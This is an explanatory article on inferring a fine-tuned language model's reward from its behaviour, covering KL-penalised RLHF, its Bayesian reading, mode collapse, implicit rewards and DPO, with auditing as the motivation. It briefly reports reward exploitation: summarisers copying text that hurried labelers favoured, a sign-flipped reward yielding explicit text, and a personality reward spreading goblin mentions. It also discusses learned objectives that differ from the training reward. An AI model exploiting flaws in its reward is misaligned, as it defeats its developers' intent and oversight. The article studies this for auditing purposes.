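# Inferring a fine-tuned model's reward from its behaviour

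## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

Companies that build language models usually finish them with a round of reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Outsiders rarely see the reward, and the developers, who can, do not always know what it taught the model. Inferring the reward from behaviour means working out which reward would have led to the finished model's responses. The general problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and researchers studied it in taxi drivers well before anyone tried it on language models.

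### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For example, if an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model gives that answer one time in a hundred. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y|x), and each answer it gives is one sample from that distribution. We need to explain the distribution, and a single answer is weak evidence about it.

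Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reshapes that distribution in two steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) is an early example, which used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model wrote four continuations of each prompt, and paid labelers picked the best. The researchers first trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a number r(x,y), so that the labelers' picks tended to get the highest numbers. They then trained the language model (the "policy") to score well with the reward model. The first step used about 5,000 labels for style tasks and 60,000 for summarising, while the second used two million sampled responses. So the language model learned mostly from the reward model's estimates of human judgement, rather than directly from the labelers' choices.

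The second step turns the starting model, π₀, into the tuned model, π. The starting model may already have been modified. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had trained theirs further on a collection of books and lowered its temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely.

### The KL penalty

If training pursues the reward alone, things go wrong quickly. A reward model is an approximation, and a policy that optimises hard against it will find text that scores well because of the approximation's errors, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without one, they got strings like "easily easily easily". The usual remedy charges the tuned model for moving away from the starting model, and measures the move by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

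KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, one cheerful and one flat. The starting model gives each with probability 0.5; the tuned model gives the cheerful one with probability 0.9. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is zero for two identical models. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.511, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on direction. If the tuned model ever gives a response to which the starting model assigned probability zero, the penalty is infinite. If it instead stops giving the flat response altogether, the penalty is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

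Training then maximises

expected r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. Say the cheerful response earns a reward of 1 and the flat one 0. With β = 0.1, the tuned model above scores 0.9 − 0.037 = 0.863, against 0.5 for the starting model, so the move pays. With β = 2 it scores 0.9 − 0.736 = 0.164, and it would have done better to stay where it was. A small change in behaviour can therefore come from a weak reward or from a strict penalty. The distribution that strikes the best balance, the target distribution, has a closed form: π₀(y|x) times exp(r(x,y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Most attempts to read a reward back out of a tuned model lean on that formula in some way.

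According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty kept the outputs varied and held the policy in the region where the reward model was still accurate. It was also part of what defined the style tasks, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and relevant. For summarising, the team fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for the style tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. At 10 nats, a typical 24-token continuation from the tuned model was about 22,000 times more likely under that model than under the starting model.

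### Running the process backwards

Reinforcement learning maps a reward to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from the behaviour, an idea that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) traces to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. There were many, so they needed rules of thumb to choose one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations and performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never identify that reward. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues allowed for them in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008)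 by assuming that a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so that one more unit of reward makes a path e times as likely. They fitted this model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and inferred a penalty for each type of road and turn. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route covered 79% of the distance the drivers travelled, compared with 72% for a model that assumed they took the fastest route. The target distribution for a tuned language model contains the same exponential, but multiplies it by the starting model's probabilities.

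In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) treat the responses of an RLHF-trained language model as an expert's demonstrations and look for the reward behind them. For someone who only wants to imitate an expert, a wrong reward is good enough if it produces the right behaviour, a point that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes about IRL in general. But nobody needs IRL to imitate a language model that they can already run. Here the aim is to learn the reward itself, which is a higher standard than reproducing the behaviour.

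Auditing is one reason to infer a model's reward. Some developers keep most details of their models private (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*), so an outside auditor may have only the developer's word about what the training rewarded, or no statement at all. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents reward inference as a tool for auditors and regulators who want to check what a model's training has made it pursue.

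The other reason applies even to a developer who has every file. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models behind ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. The cause was a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that the signal scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's own account, reports that goblins became more common again in that model, even though it never launched with the Nerdy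 personality. OpenAI had the reward all along but did not know that it favoured goblins, so a method that could infer this from the tuned model's behaviour would have been useful a few releases earlier.

### Four things called "the model's reward"

The goblins also show how loosely people use the phrase "the model's reward". It can refer to at least four things, and the summarising experiments of Ziegler and colleagues help distinguish them. Their tuned models became what the team called "smart copiers". In the models' summaries, 98% of sentences were copied whole from the source for news articles, and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for the news articles and 96% for the posts.

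The training reward is the score that the procedure was set to increase. In this case it was the output of the reward model, which differed from what the researchers wanted. They had told labelers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and since a copied sentence is easy to verify, labelers in a hurry may have checked only for copying. The difference was much greater in another run, where a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. The model learned to write sexually explicit text because labelers had been told to rate such text very low.

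An observer who has only the summaries can look for a reward, or scoring rule, that would lead to the same summaries if a model were trained on it. "Copy whole sentences, but skip the greeting at the top" might be one such rule. Many such rules exist for any behaviour, so finding one is only a modest achievement. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "behavioral objective" for what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover, and notes that even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

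Some of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from the starting model rather than the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' tuned model opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time over all news articles, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a preamble such as "Winner:". The starting model also avoided copying preambles (10% over all articles, 1.0% with a preamble), so they conclude only that their reward model favoured copying, not that it punished copied preambles. When they began from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the share of copied sentences after reinforcement learning fell to 30% for news and 6% for Reddit. (The comparison is imperfect because labelers were judging each model's own output, and the reward models would have differed somewhat.) GPT-5.5 presents a similar problem. Its own reward may still have favoured creatures,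 or earlier models' answers may have carried the habit into its training data, and one could not tell which from its answers alone.

The last thing one might infer is the aim that the model acts on, if it has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* discusses systems that themselves search for actions that serve some objective, and calls that objective the "mesa-objective". It depends on the system's internal workings and need not match the training reward. A summariser might copy because it represents something like the labelers' approval and works towards it, or it might copy out of something closer to habit, with no goal behind it. On ordinary articles, both would write the same summaries. People usually mean this kind of aim when they worry about what a model "wants", but the evidence for it is the least direct.

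### What the observer can see

How much we can infer depends on our access to the model. We separate three levels of access, which correspond roughly to the black-, grey- and white-box access described by Casper and colleagues.

An observer who has access only to samples can send prompts and read responses. Access to probabilities also lets the observer find out how likely the model was to give a particular response, including one that someone else wrote. Consider again a continuation of 24 tokens. Even if the model gives each token a probability of one half, which is generous, the whole continuation turns up about once in 17 million samples, too rarely to estimate its probability by counting. An observer with access to probabilities gets the number from a single query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a related case for giving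 evaluators log-probabilities, so that they can estimate a model's propensities directly instead of relying on sampling.

The weights are the numbers that make up the network. Anyone who has them can compute any probability, study the model's internal activations and train it further. The weights do not contain the training reward, which in the work of Ziegler and colleagues was a separate network. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), access to weights does not normally include access to the training data either. Casper and colleagues use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, code and data about how a model was developed. An auditor with enough of this information could look up the training reward, and would need inference only to find out what the model had learned from it.

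*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading companies' systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and describes anything beyond it as "highly limited". Unlike ordinary audits, reward inference also calls for access to the starting model, because that model accounts for part of the tuned model's behaviour. The observer may have different levels of access to the two models. For example, an auditor may have the tuned model's weights but never have seen a response from the starting model.

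## Why can fine-tuning with a KL penalty be described as Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by how probable the observed evidence would be if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results to sum to one (the posterior). The target distribution for a tuned language model has the same form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(x,y)/β) as the likelihood. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is an approximate Bayesian update of the starting model, and that "reinforcement learning" is a rather misleading name for it. The derivation matters more here than the name, because it relates the reward to the behaviour precisely enough that one might hope to infer the reward from the behaviour.

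### Maximising reward alone

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.7. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C adds 0.02 to the average, and moving it from B to C adds 0.01, so the model with the highest average reward always answers C. With any number of responses, always giving the one with the highest reward maximizes the average, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them gives the same average.

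Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response, the optimal model would still repeat the single response with the highest reward. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

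Collapse also removes the evidence an observer would need to infer the rewards. If a model always answers C, the observer can tell that C had the highest reward, but the rewards of A and B could have been 0 and 1, or 1.9 and −50. The model's answers also no longer reflect the starting model's preferences.

### Deriving the target distribution

For a single prompt x, the penalised objective written out in full is

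J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. To combine them, write the reward as a logarithm as well, using r(x,y) = β log exp(r(x,y)/β). This gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The right-hand side is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) do not sum to one, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

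Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now π\* is a proper distribution, and Z(x) π\*(y|x) can stand in for the awkward terms. Since Z(x) is the same for every response, its logarithm comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The tuned model π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible π is π\* itself, with a score of β log Z(x). (This is the divergence from the target. The penalty in the original objective is the divergence from the starting model.)

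Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved this along these lines in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. According to them, Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimum without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the result was already known in the literature on "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

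In the three-response example with β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 2.793. Dividing by that sum gives the target. A smaller β makes the multipliers more extreme:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
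| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

At β = 1 the target has an average reward of 1.350 and lies 0.323 nats from the starting model, so it scores 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027. This equals ln 2.793, as the identity implies. The untrained model scores 0.7. The collapsed model that always answers C scores 2 − ln 5 = 0.391, which is worse than not training at all.

B's probability falls slightly, from 0.3 to 0.292, even though its reward of 1 is above the starting model's average of 0.7. This is because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.027 here. An observer who sees a response become rarer therefore can't conclude that its reward was below average.

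### The Bayesian reading

Reading the formula as Bayes' rule requires turning the reward into a likelihood. This can be the probability exp(r(x,y)/β) that an imaginary judge approves a response y. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative, which Korbak and colleagues assume. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing the target, because Z(x) shrinks by the same factor as each exp(r(x,y)/β). At β = 1, the judge then approves A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368, and C always.

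Suppose that the starting model wrote a response and the judge approved it. To find the probability that it was A, B or C, Bayes' rule multiplies each response's prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.068 for A, 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.110 for B, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.378, gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same numbers as in the table. The starting model is the prior, the judge's approval is the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior.

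The judge illustrates what Korbak and colleagues call an "optimality variable". Training proceeds as if the judge had approved, although nobody observes an approval. So the Bayesian reading describes the form of the mathematics and doesn't imply that the network reasons about evidence. Halving β squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as updating on two independent approvals instead of one. A statistician would normally get the strength of the evidence from an account of how it arose, but here the developer chooses it by setting β. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

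The word "variational" refers to how training finds the posterior. Computing the posterior directly would require Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ responses of 24 tokens. Variational inference avoids this sum by searching a family of distributions that are easy to sample from for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution that the network can produce with some setting of its weights. By the identity above, maximising J(π) minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), so training is a search of this kind. One can estimate J(π) from the model's own samples without knowing Z(x).

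Dividing the identity by β gives

J(π)/β = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π\*) ≤ log Z(x)

With the shifted rewards, Z(x) is the overall probability that the judge approves, which is 0.378 in the example. Statisticians call this the evidence, and J(π)/β is a lower bound on its logarithm, known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. (Korbak, Perez and Buckley also use "evidence" for exp(r/β), which most textbooks would call the likelihood.) For the untrained model the bound is −1.3, while log 0.378 is −0.973, so training has to close a gap of 0.327.

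Korbak and colleagues say that their account is preliminary. It offers little guidance on choosing β, and it does not explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. If rewards under the starting model follow a bell curve, the formula produces that relation across a series of targets with different values of β, but a model partway through training need not be the target for any β.

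### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian view splits fine-tuning into what Korbak and colleagues call modelling, which means deciding what the target distribution should be, and inference, which means sampling from that distribution or something close to it. Either can fail without the other. The goblins in OpenAI's models look like a modelling failure, since a perfect optimiser would have produced them too. If a network never learned to write some rare but excellent kind of answer, that would be an inference failure. Working out the reward from the finished model requires assuming that inference went well, but real training often stops short of the target, and the resulting errors will then look like features of the reward.

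Modelling does not have to start from a numerical reward. Suppose that a dialogue system must never curse, but may otherwise speak as before. Let b(y) equal 1 for permitted text and 0 for text that contains a curse. The target is then

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) b(y) / Z(x)

Responses that contain a curse get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities. (Korbak, Perez and Buckley take this example from earlier work but print the definition of b backwards, with 1 for text that contains a curse. Their next sentence makes the intended definition clear.) In the three-response example, banning A leaves B with probability 0.6 and C with 0.4. Z(x) is 0.5, the share of the starting model's responses that are allowed.

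Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this target for mathematical proofs, replacing the list of curses with a program that checks each proof. They note that, of all distributions that contain only correct answers, it is the closest to the starting model. They also show that when ordinary fine-tuning gives a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the KL-penalised target approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks towards zero. At β exactly zero there is no penalty, and all mixtures of correct answers are equally good.

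The inference step does not have to involve training either. To sample from a filtered target, one can let the starting model write responses and discard those that break the rule. The same method works for a graded reward if one keeps each response with a probability equal to the judge's probability of approving it. In the example at β = 1, this means keeping about 38% of the draws, and the ones kept follow the target exactly. Korbak and colleagues count this and other ways of modifying generation as counterparts of the sampling methods statisticians use instead of fitting an approximation. The drawback is that filtering can take a lot of computation for every response, whereas training takes it only once. If a target lies 10 nats from the starting model, as far as Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model moved, exact filtering needs at least 22,000 draws on average for each response it keeps.

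### Approaching the target from the other side

Optimising the penalised objective minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), usually called the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own responses. The forward KL, KL(π\* ‖ π), averages over responses drawn from the target instead. Both are zero when π equals π\*, so they have the same optimum if the network can represent the target exactly, but their optima can differ greatly if it can't.

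Suppose the target gives each of two good responses a probability of 0.4995 and nonsense a probability of 0.001. Only two models are available. The narrow model gives one good response a probability of 0.998, and the other good response and nonsense 0.001 each. The broad model gives each good response a probability of 0.25 and nonsense 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.68 for the narrow model and 2.76 for the broad one, so minimising it selects the narrow model. The forward KL is 2.76 for the narrow model and 0.69 for the broad one, so minimising it selects the broad model. This difference is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

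*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduces generative distributional control, which uses the forward KL. The developer specifies constraints, finds the distribution closest to the starting model that satisfies them, and then trains the network to match it. The constraints can apply to single responses, such as a ban on curses, or to the whole distribution, such as a requirement that half of all generated texts mention women. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues say that reward maximisation cannot express the second kind, because a reward scores one response at a time.

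The reward needed to reach a given target depends on the starting model. Suppose two developers each want exactly 50% of their model's texts to mention women, with β = 1. If the first developer's starting model mentions women in 20% of its texts, the right reward for each text that does so is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the second's does so in 40%, the right reward is about 0.41. Each developer has to know the starting rate to choose the reward, and an observer who recovered either reward would learn as much about the starting model as about the developer's wishes.

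Korbak and colleagues use this method to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They reason that distribution matching must account for the success, because it works well without reward maximisation, whereas maximising reward without it leads to collapse. The argument is fair for the objective, but the two approaches are harder to separate in their optimisation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that distribution matching has the same noisy gradients as reinforcement learning, and they improved it by subtracting a baseline from the score, a standard remedy in reinforcement learning. Minimising forward KL also does not guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for idealised mixtures of distributions, minimising forward KL on training data that cover only some kinds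 of behaviour eliminates the others entirely.

### What is the penalty for?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley think that the Bayesian reading explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective. On a more deflationary view, the penalty is a useful hack. The best answer given what a model knows isn't random, so perhaps we should eventually want a model that always gives its best answer. If users want ten different drafts, the reward can be lower for drafts that resemble earlier ones, and staying close to text from the web seems an odd way to get variety. On this view, the penalty helps mainly during training, by keeping the model trying different responses and by slowing its changes so that the reward model can keep up. Other ways of limiting the rate of change might work as well.

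The opposing view puts more weight on the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how to use language models safely as predictors, and for that purpose the starting model is valuable because of its probabilities. Fine-tuning with the penalty produces a conditional version of that predictor, which writes what the starting model would write given that the judge approves. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model writes whatever the judge scores highest, and the judge may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues add that the full distribution is useful even when only one answer is wanted. It can be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and a vote over several sampled answers is often better than the single most probable one.

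The disagreement seems to depend on two questions. The first is whether developers will ever have feedback good enough to optimise without restraint. Someone who doubts this will want to keep the fine-tuned model near the starting model permanently. The second is whether a language model should represent some distribution over texts or be a decision-maker, for which variety matters only if it serves a goal.

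The experiments don't strongly support either side. *Conditioning Predictive Models* favours the conditional reading but concedes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. It cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the measured reward at a given distance but not the true reward. It also doubts that the convergence result holds for early stopping, or for the limits on step size built into common training algorithms. This matters for inferring rewards because a model trained without a penalty and stopped early has no β to put into the formula.

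*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a larger penalty (β = 0.04) delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems, but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method. The paper's explanation is that the penalty held the model too close to its starting point and restricted exploration. So the penalty may keep a model's responses varied while also keeping them close to the starting model's. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly finds, from theory, that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy, and that this trade-off is worthwhile only if the starting model is already reasonably capable.

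### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues say the penalty preserves the starting model's fluency and diversity. A formal result supports them. If the starting model gives every response some probability, then so does the target, because exp(r/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a penalised model cannot collapse onto one response or a few. But these probabilities can be very small. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, C has a probability of 0.99993, so an observer who drew a thousand samples would probably see neither A nor B.

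GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this the centre of their case. They compare two responses under the target, which removes Z(x):

log [π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x)] = log [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β

If the starting model gives two responses equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A better optimiser would not help, because the target distribution itself gives the other response almost no probability. The formula also predicts the β at which the model's preferred response should change. In a toy problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the starting model preferred the lower-reward option, they calculated that the switch should come at β ≈ 0.132.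 When they trained models at a range of β values, it came between 0.15 and 0.10.

Penalising the forward divergence from the starting model, KL(π₀ ‖ π), instead makes the collapse gentler but does not prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to β π₀(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example at β = 0.1, C's share is then 0.946 rather than 0.99993. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for the collapse, which in this example guarantees that C has at least 99% of the probability once β is below 0.0125.

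"Designed to mode collapse" is harder to defend as a description when rewards are equal, as in much current training, where a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. The last term of the formula is then zero, so two correct answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, at any β. If one was a hundred times more common before, it still is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. That is a reasonable goal, but the target distribution inherits the imbalance from the starting model and removes no diversity among correct answers.

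Their own experiment suggests that there is another cause as well. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, across several values of β, the model eventually gave only one answer, usually "1", which the starting model output more often. According to the formula, the model should have kept the starting model's ratio of "1"s to "2"s. Unless the starting model almost never output "2", these runs went past their target, which the target's shape cannot explain.

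A second group of papers attributes the problem to the approximation. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the target for correct answers is diverse enough, but that reverse KL leads the model to settle on part of it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can happen when the network can't represent the target exactly. If β is small enough, a more accurate model scores higher even if it is much less varied. Suppose a varied model is right 98% of the time and is 1 nat from the starting model, while a repetitive one is right 99.9% of the time and is 5 nats away. At β = 0.1, the varied model scores 0.88 and the repetitive one 0.499. At β = 0.001, they score 0.979 and 0.994.

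GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the mode-seeking intuition comes from simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, and need not apply to flexible ones like language models. But the result with "1" and "2" suggests that flexibility in principle may not be enough. *ARMOR* (2026) offers some further evidence for dropped modes. As β increased in its experiments, KL(π ‖ π₀) shrank quickly while KL(π₀ ‖ π) stayed large, as expected if the tuned model had stopped using some of the starting model's ways of reasoning. However, KL(π₀ ‖ π) would also stay large if the model had only stopped giving wrong answers, so I would not put much weight on this result alone.

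As a remedy, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps the idea of a reward-weighted target and approximates forward KL within small groups of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target by adjusting the reward. They give every response above a quality threshold a bonus or deduction that cancels the starting model's preferences, so that all good responses become equally likely. In the running example with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, this would cut C's reward from 2 to about 1.41 and leave B's at 1. With this method, many of their "1 or 2" runs produced both answers about equally often. On open-ended questions, it also did better than two standard algorithms on most measures of diversity, but those algorithms had barely reduced diversity. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with the two algorithms, a change well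 within the margin of error.

Which diagnosis is right affects what reward someone should infer. Suppose the starting model could produce two proofs of a theorem and the tuned model only ever produces one. If the target collapsed, the missing proof earned a lower reward, though perhaps only slightly lower. If the optimiser dropped that proof, the two may have earned exactly the same reward. The tuned model's samples would look alike in both cases.

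## What does comparing the tuned model with its starting model reveal?

If a tuned model never writes a particular proof, sampling from it reveals very little about that proof's reward. It is much more useful to query the tuned model and its starting model once each for the proof's probability, which shows how much training lowered it. If training reached the target distribution, comparing that drop with the change in another proof's probability shows exactly how much lower the first proof's reward was.

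### Solving the formula for the reward

The target distribution is π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), or log-ratio, measures how much more likely fine-tuning made a response. Researchers call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. An observer with access to both models' probabilities can compute it for any response, given β. The other term contains Z(x), which the observer doesn't know, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the three-response example at β = 1:

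| Response | Starting probability | Tuned probability | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

The implicit rewards are 1 apart, like the true rewards. Adding β log Z(x), which is 1.027 here, would give the true rewards. Without this term, the observer can't tell rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from rewards of 10, 11 and 12, and can't compare responses to different prompts.

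The method works even when samples are useless. At β = 0.1, nearly every sample is C, and A has a probability of about five in a billion. A's implicit reward is still −1.839, compared with −0.839 for B and 0.161 for C, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C are again 1.

In practice, very small probabilities are less reliable. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the model samples during training. If a response never comes up, its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses, so there is no reason to expect it to match the value given by the formula.

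The formula also does not show when training has failed to optimise the intended reward. The tuned model is exactly optimal for the implicit reward unless it writes something to which the starting model gave probability zero. For example, the model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to output "1" or "2" with equal rewards usually ended up giving only "1". If the starting model wrote "1" 60% of the time and the tuned model 99.9%, then at β = 0.1 the implicit reward of "1" would be 0.65 higher than that of "2", although the true rewards were equal.

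### Training on the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same identity as a training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skip the separate reward model of RLHF and adjust the language model itself until its implicit reward accounts for people's choices. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

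P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With rewards of 2 and 1, for example, people would choose C over B 73% of the time. Since only the difference matters, β log Z(x) cancels and the implicit reward can take the place of r. If someone preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

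Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making y₁ more likely relative to y₂, with larger adjustments for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. If people choose C over B 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by 1, their true difference. The procedure doesn't need Z(x) or any new samples from the model during training.

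Rafailov and colleagues also prove in *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* that this shortcut doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. For every reward, there is a model whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant that depends on the prompt.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At any given divergence from the starting model, DPO achieved more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In theory both methods have the same optimum, so the result suggests that PPO did not reach it. If so, a reward inferred by comparing a PPO-trained model with its starting model could be inaccurate.

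A model trained with DPO has no separate scoring rule to check the implicit reward against. The evidence of what people wanted is their choices, and real datasets often contain only one choice per pair. A single choice looks like a 100% preference, so widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers the loss. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Fisch and colleagues, who found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity for this kind of reason. A large implicit reward may therefore reflect long training as much as a strong preference.

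### Change is not the same as preference

The response that the tuned model writes most often may not have the highest implicit reward. In the three-response example at β = 4, the target gives A a probability of 0.41, B 0.32 and C 0.27. A is the worst response, but it is still the most common because the starting model favoured it and the penalty is strict. Ranking the responses by these probabilities alone would reverse their correct order. Their implicit rewards are −0.78, 0.22 and 1.22, which correctly put C first.

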